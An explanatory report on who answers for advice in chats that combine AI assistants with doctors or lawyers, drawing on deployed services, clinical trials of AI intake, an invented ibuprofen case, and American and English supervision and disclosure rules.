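# Accountability and reliance in chats that combine professionals with AI assistants

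## What a mixed chat is, and what responsibility and reliance mean in it

A mixed chat is a conversation or case in which a patient or client gets messages from both an AI assistant and a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or tax adviser. Usually the AI first records the person's problem and history (intake), then passes the case to the professional (the handoff), typically as a summary with a transcript attached.

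A chat may give the person general information (ibuprofen is a common painkiller) or individualised advice, meaning a diagnosis, legal opinion or recommendation fitted to their situation (take ibuprofen for that knee). Licensing rules mostly concern individualised advice. Google Research, in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, interprets the medical rule as requiring a licensed professional to approve any individual diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient hears it. Some companies now sell services that do not work this way.

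Counsel Health, an American primary care company, lets people message its AI about their symptoms and add a doctor to the same conversation. The AI is free. Adding a doctor costs $29, and one usually joins within 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *Oura makes bet on AI in healthcare with $625M Counsel Health buy* that Oura, which makes a smart ring, plans to buy the company for $625 million in cash. Amazon has put a similar assistant, Health AI, on its main website. It can refer a user to a clinician at One Medical, Amazon's primary care business. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* that the clinician also receives a summary of the chat if the patient agrees. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI that handles repeat prescriptions under a special agreement with the state.

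### When the professional acts

These services differ most in the moment at which the professional steps in.

The professional can act after the AI's intake. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a strict version, a Google research system that takes the patient's history but is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or a plan. A doctor reviews the case, edits the AI's draft message, and either signs it off or asks the patient to come for a consultation. The patient receives nothing individualised before the doctor signs. Counsel's doctors also join after an AI intake, but by then the AI has given what the company calls initial guidance, and a patient who is satisfied with it may never add a doctor.

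The professional can also watch live. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a Google trial at a Boston clinic in which a hundred adult patients chatted with the AI before an appointment while a doctor followed each conversation by video call and shared screen. The doctor was to stop the chat if someone seemed in danger of harming themselves or others, if the AI was causing real distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No doctor stopped a chat, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors corrected or supplemented as many as six of them. The AI had more freedom than in the strict version of supervision. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could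 safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, it gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses. The transcript and a summary then went to a different doctor, who saw the patient. Each patient therefore took up two doctors' time, which is sensible in a first trial but would be expensive as a service.

In the cheapest arrangement, the professional reviews a sample of cases afterwards. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is meant to reach that stage. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, at $4 each, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. The AI may only renew what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and may not renew controlled drugs. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported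 in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Sampling was therefore still only planned, and Doctronic's doctors were still acting after the intake.

### Who is involved, and what each can see

At least four parties have a hand in a mixed chat, and often five. Besides the person and the professional there is the deployer, the clinic, firm or company that offers the AI to patients or clients, and the developer, the company that built the AI system or the model under it. There may also be an approving body. Approval here means any formal permission for an AI to do a task, whether it comes from a regulator, a licensing body, a state pilot programme or simply an employer. In a typical service they stand roughly like this:

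| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Their own symptoms and habits, and the messages in the chat; seldom how closely the professional read them | What to disclose, and whether to follow the advice |
| Professional | The summary, usually the transcript, sometimes the full record | What to ask again, change, approve or refuse |
| Deployer | Logs of many chats, and the professionals' workload | Which AI to use, which records it can read, how long a professional has for each case |
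| Developer | How the model was built and how it did in tests | The model's behaviour, and when it changes |
| Approving body | Mostly what the company reports | The conditions of the permission, and whether it continues |

Real services don't always give each role to one separate company. Doctronic is both developer and deployer, and it also supplies the supervising doctors. Counsel's service inside the Oura app spreads one role over several companies. Oura runs the app and charges $159 a year, of which $76.50 goes to a separate body, Counsel Medical Group, for the doctors' visits. Oura's disclosure states that the group's physicians provide the care and that Oura does not. A patient who taps a button in Oura's app may not have noticed that another organization provides the care.

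Access to the medical record varies just as much, and it matters more than almost anything else in the table. In the Boston study, the treating doctors could see the record but the AI could not. Independent raters judged the two about equal on diagnosis and on the safety of their plans, but preferred the doctors' plans for practicality and cost. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam think the missing context is part of the reason. Counsel links a patient's records at sign-up, with consent. Amazon's summary includes medicines and allergies if the record is available. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's AI should have to see the record held by the patient's regular doctor, and compares that ideal with the information clinicians across the country normally have when they renew a prescription.

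Amazon also lets patients withhold the summary from the clinician because, by the company's account in Fierce Healthcare, some people tell an AI things they would not tell their own doctor. That is a fair reason, but the clinician may then start with less information than the AI had.

The approving body is usually the party least involved in individual chats. Doctronic operates under a 12-month agreement between the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) and the state's licensing division. The office receives monthly reports, including analyses of cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and it can demand changes. It also states that it does not endorse the product. This kind of approval lets a company try something under supervision, but a patient who hears "approved by the state" could easily think it means more.

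### Accountability, liability and blame

When advice goes wrong, people who ask who was responsible may mean accountability, liability or moral blame. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what was said, whether to the person who received the advice, an employer or a licensing body. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation for harm. Moral blame is a judgement on someone who knew better, or should have, and had a real chance to act otherwise.

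Blame, accountability and liability can easily occur without one another. If a doctor approves a hundred AI drafts without reading them and by luck none causes harm, she owes no compensation, but she deserves blame and her licensing board would have good reason to call her in. A clinic that trained its staff well may have to pay for one nurse's mistake, although hardly anyone would think worse of the clinic. An AI holds no licence and owns no money, so accountability and liability have to fall on people and companies, whether or not a machine can be blamed. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, by Google DeepMind's Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), uses the term "triadic care" for a hoped-for arrangement in which the AI helps the patient under a physician's clinical authority. Their system is for research only, and assigning authority over an AI is easier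 than exercising it.

Four legal ideas do most of the work in disputes over money. The account here follows American law, where most of these services operate.

An injured person usually seeks compensation by claiming negligence. They must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused the injury.

A professional fails when they fall below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional in the same field would have done. Expert witnesses tell the court what competent practitioners actually do, so the standard can change with practice and may in time include the use of AI.

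Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for faults its staff commit in the course of their work, even if management did nothing wrong. It generally doesn't cover independent contractors, and many doctors are contractors. A hospital that presented a contractor to patients as its own doctor may still have to pay for that doctor's faults.

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, usually without requiring proof of carelessness. The defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing error in a particular item, or a missing warning. American courts have been slow to apply this to healthcare software, largely reasoning that the software only makes recommendations and a doctor decides. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, found that few cases had been decided and that product liability rules fit software poorly.

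The companies can also use contracts to shift the cost to one another. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, expects this to make lawsuits harder for patients because the defendants "may point to one another as the party at fault".

### Reasonable reliance

To rely on advice is to act on it without checking it. People have to do this all the time. Almost nobody, for example, verifies the dose on a pharmacist's label. Reliance is reasonable when a sensible person would do the same in the circumstances, which depends on the information the person had at the time rather than on the outcome.

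A mixed chat involves at least two layers of reliance. The patient relies on the message, perhaps because she believes a doctor has checked it. The doctor relies on the summary, perhaps because he believes the AI asked the usual questions. Each belief may be reasonable on its own, but if both people slightly overestimate how much was checked, a mistake can go unnoticed because each assumes someone else looked for it.

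The companies encourage people to rely on these chats but also warn of the AI's limits. Oura offers "health answers you can trust" around the clock, then says further down that the AI's guidance does not replace clinical judgment. Someone with a sore knee at midnight, when no doctor is on duty until eight, has to decide which statement to act on.

### An invented case: ibuprofen for a sore knee

In an invented case, a woman writes in her clinic's chat that her knee has been hurting for a week. The clinic licenses an AI from a developer and has approved it to do the intake and draft replies. A doctor must approve each draft before it is sent. The AI asks how the pain began, whether the knee is swollen and whether she can put weight on it. It doesn't ask about blood thinners, drugs that make clots less likely and bleeding more likely. She takes one but doesn't mention it, because she isn't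 asked and the drug seems unrelated to her knee. The clinic's record lists it, but the AI cannot read the record.

The AI drafts advice to take ibuprofen. A doctor opens the draft and approves it forty seconds later. The patient follows the advice and within days is in hospital with a bleed. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, and it interferes with clotting in a different way from her blood thinner, so taking the two together is a well-known danger.

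In forty seconds, a person reading at an ordinary pace can read about 160 words, which is enough for the draft and perhaps a short summary, but not for the transcript and the record as well. Even someone who read the full transcript could easily have missed the problem, because it was a missing question rather than a wrong answer. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) opens with a similar hypothetical, in which an algorithm clears a young man to go home without considering his family's history of early cardiac deaths, and he dies six weeks later.

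In order of time, the mistake could have been stopped at these points:

1. The developer could have tested the AI on patients who take blood thinners, and made it ask about other medicines before suggesting any drug.
2. The clinic could have run such tests itself before approving the AI, or made approval depend on them.
3. The clinic could have connected the AI to the record, or added a fixed question about medicines to every intake.
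4. The patient could have mentioned the blood thinner unasked.
5. An automatic check could have compared the draft with her list of medicines, or the draft could have carried a warning for anyone on blood thinners.
6. The doctor could have noticed the missing question, opened the record, or written back to ask.
7. The clinic could have given the doctor more time for each draft, or flagged approvals as quick as this one.
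8. The patient could have read the leaflet in the packet, or asked a pharmacist.

The clinic's doctor acted after the intake. A doctor watching live could have noticed the missing question at any point in the conversation and typed it in. Under sampling at Utah's planned rate of 10%, a reviewer would read only one in ten chats like this one, and only after the patient had her advice. Sampling is better at finding a fault that repeats. If the AI skips the question every time, the chance that the sample includes at least one affected chat passes 90% at the twenty-second such patient, though the reviewer still has to notice that the question is missing.

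## How an AI briefs a patient or client before the professional joins

The trouble in the invented knee case began when the AI failed to ask about other medicines, before the doctor approved a bad draft in forty seconds. Much of what a professional knows on joining a mixed chat comes from the AI's intake questions. In three published studies, a total of about 1,800 real patients, or relatives answering for them, went through an AI intake.

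### From consent to handoff

An intake usually begins with consent. The service tells the person that an AI will ask the questions, who can read the answers and how long they are kept. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, also recommend that services ask for separate permission before using identifiable chats to train a model. People who skim this step may hide a drinking habit because they think their insurer will read about it, or assume that a doctor is following the chat at midnight when nobody is on duty.

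The AI next asks an open question, such as what is troubling the person today, without offering a menu of symptoms. In an analysis of 302 consultations with human doctors, cited by Sorin and Klang, patients gave longer descriptions and more distinct symptoms after a general opening question than when the doctor asked them to confirm a problem already named. An AI that takes the booking reason as settled may also ask about the wrong problem. When Google tested its medical AI, AMIE, at the Boston clinic, two people turned out to want to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, according to Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and both people left the trial because it excluded those topics.

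The AI's follow-up questions have to clarify the problem the person named and also cover things she didn't mention. Someone who says she is tired may mean that she falls asleep at her desk, lacks strength, or stops on the stairs to catch her breath. Sorin and Klang suggest asking what makes it hard to finish an ordinary activity, which distinguishes these better than repeatedly asking for a severity score. But an AI can ask excellent questions about a patient's knee without ever asking whether she takes a blood thinner. When a doctor invites further concerns, even small changes in wording may matter. In a study of 20 family doctors and 224 patients, doctors who asked about "something else" left fewer concerns unaddressed than in their earlier visits, and the visits took no longer.

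The AI then summarises what it has understood and asks the person to correct it. In an example from Sorin and Klang, a patient asks for a thyroid test, then says she has been tired for months and has slept badly since her shifts changed three weeks ago. The summary wrongly dates the tiredness from the shift change, and she corrects it, so the doctor gets the right order of events. Other mistakes are harder for a patient to spot. The AI can turn a guess, "I think this is anxiety", into a finding, "symptoms caused by anxiety". It can also record that a patient denies chest pain when it never asked about it. A tired person on a phone may well approve either mistake, so her approval is weak evidence that the summary is right.

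A concern can therefore go missing because the AI never asked about it, or because the person stated it and the summary left it out. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell these failures apart. In the knee case, the AI never asked, so the transcript didn't mention the woman's blood thinner. If she had typed its name and the summary had omitted it, a doctor who opened the transcript could have found it in seconds. A fixed question about medicines would prevent the omission in the intake, but it would not stop a summariser from leaving out the answer.

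Nobody has good figures for how often each failure happens in live intake. The closest available figure comes from a study of 100 emergency department notes, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, left clinically relevant information out of 47% of its summaries. It was condensing notes that clinicians had already written, and current models are much stronger, so that figure is a poor estimate for chats today. Sorin and Klang propose a direct test. Researchers would ask each patient separately what she hoped to discuss, withhold her list from the AI, and compare the list with the transcript and then with the summary. This would work well for worries the patient has, but it would not have caught the blood thinner, because the woman with the sore knee didn't think of her medicine as a concern. Researchers would have to compare the transcript with her medical record as well to catch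 that.

The AI has to be able to escalate urgent cases at any point in the conversation. Sorin and Klang imagine a patient who describes a rash and then mentions that she became breathless that morning. The AI should alert staff at once, before it asks anything more about the rash, and she should not have to finish the interview or approve a summary to get help. But an alert sent after hours is useless if nobody is watching the inbox. Staff may also learn to ignore alerts if too many are false.

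The handoff summary should begin with the main complaint and any recent change, and it should clearly separate today's answers from older records. The summary doesn't help if it arrives late or in a place the professional doesn't look, as sometimes happened in Boston.

### Mo: a doctor reviews every message

The clearest published design for a chat shared by a patient, an AI and a doctor is in *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes how the three shared the conversation at Alan, a French health insurer. Alan began letting members message doctors through its app in 2020, and in the summer of 2024 it added an AI assistant named Mo, built from several companies' language models.

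When a member wrote in, the AI assistant Mo restated her concern and asked whether she wanted to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If she didn't answer within 15 minutes, a doctor took over. Mo's messages appeared in a different colour from the doctors', and Mo did not operate in psychological emergencies. A general practitioner had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes after it was sent. The doctor could hide a message, but then had to take over the conversation. The doctor could also stop Mo at any time, and Mo would not resume. After Mo finished, the doctor had to read the whole exchange and write to the member to confirm Mo's advice or add to it.

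Most services probably won't want to pay for this much supervision. Even so, patients saw Mo's messages before the doctor had assessed them. Mo typically answered within seconds, and patients replied in about a minute. Since Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, a typical conversation could end in five or six minutes, well before the first review was due. The compulsory check-in at the end was therefore important because it let the doctor correct advice the patient had already read.

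Lizée and colleagues tested the arrangement over three weeks in the autumn of 2024. Of 1,566 conversations, Mo set aside 640 as out of scope, mostly because they involved insurance questions or signs of mental distress. The researchers offered Mo in 474 of the remaining 926, chosen at random, and the other 452 went to a doctor as usual. Among patients who responded to the offer, 81% chose Mo, and 298 completed the conversation.

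Patients offered Mo rated their satisfaction at 4.58 out of 5, against 4.42 in the control group, and rated clarity slightly higher too. Ratings for trust and empathy were about equal. But only 17% of the Mo group and 24% of the control group gave ratings, or very roughly 80 people against 110. With so few replies, and more from the control group, the 0.16-point difference in satisfaction shows little more than that patients didn't mind Mo.

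Doctors rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent. They marked 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. The raters were the service's own doctors, each judging conversations they had supervised, and Alan paid for the study. Nobody rated the accuracy of the doctors' own conversations in the control group, so the trial cannot show whether Mo was safer or less safe than a doctor alone. The sample was also small for detecting rare harms. If 1% of conversations were dangerous, a sample of 298 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. The eligible patients were 32 years old on average, an age at which few people take blood thinners.

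Alan has since given Mo a wider role. Alan's *Researching AI products*, from November 2025, describes members sharing skin pictures and laboratory results with Mo, and Mo following up a few days after a conversation. It also credits Mo with 30% of the traffic to Alan's video consultations. The 2024 trial excluded every conversation with a picture or document attached, so its safety ratings do not cover such conversations.

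Alan's supervision of its assistant, Mo, also seems to have changed. In November 2024, Alan promised in *Is AI ready for patients?* that a doctor would verify every message within 15 minutes. By July 2026, its chief executive, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, described a system of 20 AI agents, a couple of which assess every conversation and send doubtful ones to the medical team for review within 15 minutes. *French upstart Alan wants to bring more AI to Canada’s health insurance* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports his account and adds that Mo passes users to doctors with a full record of the chat. An undated company page, *Where insurance, care, and prevention finally work together*, advertises a round-the-clock assistant whose chats the medical team reviews daily. Neither description mentions a doctor reading each message. If Alan has dropped that rule, a doctor now sees a conversation promptly only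 when another AI has flagged it, and an AI that checks for bad answers may not notice that a necessary question was never asked.

### What the professional gains from the briefing

The largest trial of AI intake took place in two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot, PreA, on their own, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without it. They analysed 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. PreA took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report that the specialist read just before the patient came in.

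Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. Help from staff made no significant difference. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each PreA report, so they saved a little over a minute per patient overall. At the reading pace in the knee case, 15 seconds is enough for about 60 words. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, more than the consultation time it saved. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describes this as partly a transfer of effort to patients. He also doubts that shorter visits are better when they were so short to begin with.

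The specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, against 1.73 for the control reports. But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any page of relevant history would be more useful than that. A short form asking patients what was wrong and which medicines they took would have been a fairer comparison, and much cheaper than PreA. Patients also found communication easier after using PreA, but they knew whether they had used it, which may have influenced their answers.

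Tao and colleagues then compared PreA's reports with the specialists' own notes. They agreed on about two thirds of histories and diagnoses and on 71% of suggested tests, and explicitly disagreed in fewer than 6% of cases. Most of the other cases had no doctor's note to compare. The specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Basu notes that the trial had no safety end point, so it did not measure how often PreA missed an important fact or invented one. The trial shows that an AI can prepare a specialist quickly in a crowded hospital, but it does not establish whether patients got better care.

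The Boston study is smaller but followed what happened to the patients. AMIE's chats had five phases. It opened the conversation and asked for the main complaint, took a history, asked further questions to test its provisional ideas, presented possible diagnoses, and answered the patient's questions. Before presenting any diagnosis, it summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. No supervising doctor stopped a chat. Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions when a supervisor added something, while Live Well News reported six. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it had mistaken a past operation for an upcoming one.

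Eight weeks after the visits, reviewers checked the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. The final diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on that list in 90% of cases, in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the clinician who saw the patient had usually been able to read AMIE's list. Accuracy was still high among the 46 patients with a confirming test, so the result does not depend only on doctors agreeing with the AI.

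Three doctors per case also graded the conversations. They found the medication history inadequate in only one of the 98, which suggests that a missed question like the one about the blood thinner can be rare. But they were judging transcripts, which can look thorough even when the patient has forgotten to mention a drug.

The handoff was the weak point. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, because AMIE was not part of the clinic's record system. Better software could fix most of that delay. In three quarters of the other 44 surveys, clinicians said the material helped them prepare, and several said in interviews that they checked the patient's story instead of collecting it from scratch. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge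 that the study cannot measure any benefit over an ordinary visit because it had no control group.

Newer models have surpassed the ones that Mo, PreA and AMIE ran on. Stronger models may well ask better questions and write more faithful summaries, but they will not by themselves connect an AI to the medical record or give a doctor time to read.

### Whether to tell the patient what might be wrong

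AMIE in Boston told patients what might be wrong, and Mo went further by giving advice, whereas Google's stricter design, g-AMIE, gives its opinion only to the doctor. Doctolib, a large medical booking service in France, is about to take the more open approach. From January 2027, its assistant will answer patients' health questions, drawing on their medical history if they agree, according to RTL's *Doctolib* (2026). What's Up Doc's *Doctolib lance un assistant IA pour les patients* (2026) reports that a doctors' union, the UFML-S, fears such tools will gradually replace doctors.

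One argument for telling patients the possible diagnoses is that a patient who gets no answer from the clinic's AI can ask another chatbot that knows nothing about the clinic. Almost a quarter of the Boston patients had already used a chatbot about their own health. Doctors there also found that patients who had talked to AMIE arrived with a clearer account of their problem and better questions than patients who had searched online. A patient who has to wait five days for an appointment can use that time to notice which symptoms matter. In China, 63 of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful counted its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, but that supports showing them to the doctor, not necessarily to the patient.

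However, a patient may act before the professional arrives. AMIE's top suggestion was wrong in 44% of cases, and a frightened patient may take its list of suggestions as an answer, whereas a doctor treats them as possibilities to rule out. The Boston supervisors worried that AMIE might worsen health anxiety, and that both patients and clinicians might fixate on the first diagnosis they saw. A system that only gathers information avoids suggesting a diagnosis to the patient. It also fits more easily with licensing rules that reserve individualised advice for professionals.

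None of these studies compared the two approaches directly. The better choice probably depends largely on how soon the professional joins and what the patient could do in the meantime. If a doctor will answer within 15 minutes, the patient loses very little by waiting. If the wait is several days, withholding advice leaves the patient worse off, but the patient also has more time to act on mistaken advice before the doctor can correct it. For a long wait, it seems reasonable to give a patient a list of possible causes for a cough, with clear advice on when to seek urgent help. A recommendation to take ibuprofen tonight is riskier, because the patient can follow it before anyone has checked her medicines. Even an AI that may only gather information must be able to tell a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

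### Legal intake

A law firm's AI needs to ask who the parties are before it hears the story, so that the firm can check for a conflict of interest. A doctor can treat two people who are suing each other, but a law firm generally cannot represent both. The AI therefore shouldn't begin with the kind of open question that works well in medicine.

Suppose a woman tells a law firm's chatbot that she plans to leave her husband and has moved money into an account he doesn't know about. The AI then asks for his name, and he turns out to be a client of the firm. She has not hired anyone, but the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.18, which most states follow in some form, protects what she has said as a prospective client. A lawyer who has received information that could significantly harm her may not act against her in the same matter without consent. The restriction can extend to the rest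 of the firm unless the lawyer took care to learn no more than necessary and the firm keeps that lawyer out of the case, so the firm may lose the husband as a client. It is debatable whether a transcript that no lawyer has opened counts as information a lawyer has received, but a prudent firm would design its chatbot as if it did. The association's Formal Opinion 510, from 2024, advises lawyers to limit early questions to what they need to decide whether to take the case. A chatbot following that advice would ask for names first, then a short description, and would ask for details only after the conflict check.

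The Florida Bar's Ethics Opinion 24-1, of January 2024, offers useful but nonbinding guidance on chatbots. It builds on an older Florida opinion that lets office staff interview prospective clients if they make clear that they are not lawyers, ask only for facts, and pass every legal question to a lawyer. The 2024 opinion treats those limits as a guide for AI. Under the opinion, a firm must tell people that they are communicating with an AI program and not with a lawyer or an employee. The opinion also warns against an "overly welcoming" chatbot, one that offers legal advice, is slow to identify itself, or lacks a clear disclaimer. A person using such a chatbot may reasonably believe the firm has taken her case, and in many courts that belief can help create a lawyer-client relationship that no lawyer knows about. The bar also suggests having the chatbot ask questions to find out whether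 the person already has a lawyer and, if so, say less.

The distinction between information and advice is simple but can be hard to apply. Florida generally gives people two years to sue for negligence, and a chatbot that says so is giving general information. A chatbot that takes the date of someone's accident and tells her she has until 14 March is applying the law to her case. Yet if 14 March is next Tuesday, an AI that collects her details and promises a reply within five working days could make her miss the deadline and lose her claim. The sensible answer is the one Sorin and Klang give for the breathless patient. The AI should make sure a lawyer sees the date that day and tell her that the matter may be urgent, but it need not tell her what the deadline means for her case.

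If a medical intake misses a fact, an examination or test may still reveal it. Lawyers have fewer ways to recover a missed fact, since many cases depend on what the client remembered to mention. But no published trial of legal intake is comparable to those of Mo, PreA or AMIE, so the best evidence on how people answer an AI's questions comes from patients.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

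California has the most detailed rules on labelling AI messages in medicine. Its law AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. A letter or email must begin with a notice that AI wrote it. In a continuing chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The patient must also get clear instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

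AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and deployers to use titles, phrases or letters suggesting that a licensed human is giving the care or advice when an AI is. An assistant that introduces itself as "Dr Anna" would be an obvious target. Because the law covers developers too, the state's health licensing boards can act even against companies that run no clinic.

Other governments have chosen broader rules. Utah requires people in licensed occupations to prominently disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, including personalised medical, legal and financial advice. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, in most cases by the day the service begins. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know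 they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Lizée and colleagues had designed Mo's choice screen and coloured messages with that Act in mind two years earlier.

A single notice at the top of a mixed chat is not enough because the speaker changes. A patient who has just read a doctor's message may assume the next one is also from the doctor. Mo's colours show who wrote each message, but not whether a doctor has reviewed it yet. For a patient deciding whether to take a pill, that review may matter more than who wrote the message.

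AB 3030 exempts a practice from labeling an AI-generated message if a licensed human provider has read and reviewed it. The woman with the sore knee could therefore receive the advice to take ibuprofen under her clinic's name, with no sign that an AI had drafted it, after a doctor spent forty seconds approving it. The law sets no minimum review time and does not require the doctor to open the transcript or the record.

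## The view that the professional answers for everything said in the chat

Many people think the clinic's doctor became answerable for the AI's advice to take ibuprofen when he approved it as a licensed professional. They see the AI in a mixed chat as a tool, or at most an assistant, and expect the professional to answer for what the AI tells the patient or client, much as a lawyer answers for a trainee's letter once she signs it.

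Many professionals hold this view about themselves. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* says that "the buck generally stops with the treating clinician." In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines a colleague who trusts a machine's judgement about a patient who then dies by suicide, and concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked junior doctors who would be responsible if something went wrong when AI was in use. In this small survey, 38% chose the clinician alone, another 48% chose the clinician jointly with the hospital, the developer or both, and nobody chose the developer alone.

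### The case for one accountable person

If the professional answers for everything, an injured patient can complain without first working out which company made the mistake. A doctor or lawyer has a name, a licence that a board can suspend, and usually insurance that can pay. The companies behind a mixed chat are harder to hold responsible. Counsel's service inside the Oura app, for example, involves an app maker, an AI company and a separate medical group, and each could blame the others.

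The professional is also often the last person who can stop a mistake. She can ask another question, check the record or examine the patient, which no developer can do for each patient. Having to answer for a draft gives her a reason to read it properly. If she could blame the software afterwards, her approval would be worth much less to the patient.

Doctors already sign off on trainees' work, and law partners sign letters they did not write. Google Research designed g-AMIE on this model, reasoning that physicians oversee other members of a care team while staying accountable for the patient. The comparison is good but not perfect. A supervisor learns over several months which trainee forgets to ask about medicines. The trainee also has a career to worry about and carries part of the accountability. An AI may well be more consistent than a trainee, but it cannot share the accountability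 with the doctor.

People who hold this view usually allow exceptions. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* excuses a clinician when the technology fails in a way she could not have foreseen or discovered. A professional's responsibility also depends on when they join the chat. Counsel's AI may advise a patient at midnight, for example, and a doctor may not join until eight. The patient can fairly expect that doctor to read the night's messages and correct any errors, but the doctor can hardly answer for a tablet the patient took at one o'clock.

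### Supervision rules for lawyers

American lawyers already work under rules that fit this view fairly well. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers everyone else who helps with the work. In 2012 the association changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to outside services and software. Both rules require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to set up procedures that keep the work within professional standards. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must make reasonable efforts to see that the person's conduct meets those standards.

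Neither rule makes a supervisor answer for every mistake a junior makes. She answers for someone else's misconduct if she ordered it or knowingly approved it. She also answers for it if she had authority over the person, found out in time to limit the damage, and took no reasonable steps to do so. A partner with sensible procedures doesn't normally face discipline because a paralegal ignored them, although the firm may have to compensate the client. The comparison with juniors therefore supports only a duty to supervise properly.

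The association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make sure staff are trained to follow them. How closely a lawyer must check an output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every later contract in full. But lawyers must not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules, but a firm whose chatbot answered clients' legal questions unsupervised would struggle to defend itself, even if the answers were good.

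England's regulator has allowed an AI to do more and has stated the lawyer's responsibility more strongly. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The AI takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards and, in the SRA's words, "responsible for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong". The firm must also carry insurance.

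The SRA stated this view in full, but it also made sure that the AI's job was narrow. Garfield cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, and Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that it gives no advice on the merits of a claim. Before authorising Garfield, the SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The SRA also required closer oversight during the launch. The client's approval is a limited safeguard, since a plumber chasing an unpaid invoice, for example, can confirm the amount but probably cannot tell whether the claim form is legally sound.

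One of Garfield's founders, Philip Young, is an experienced litigator, so a lawyer helped decide what the system would do. It seems fair to hold someone with that much control responsible for every output, but few doctors who answer messages for a clinic have nearly as much.

### What medical bodies expect of doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, took a similar position in a 2024 policy. Under the policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for how she responds to its recommendations. If she follows one, she should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she doesn't follow it, she should record her reasons. A doctor who approves a hundred drafts without reading them would fail this test even if no patient is harmed.

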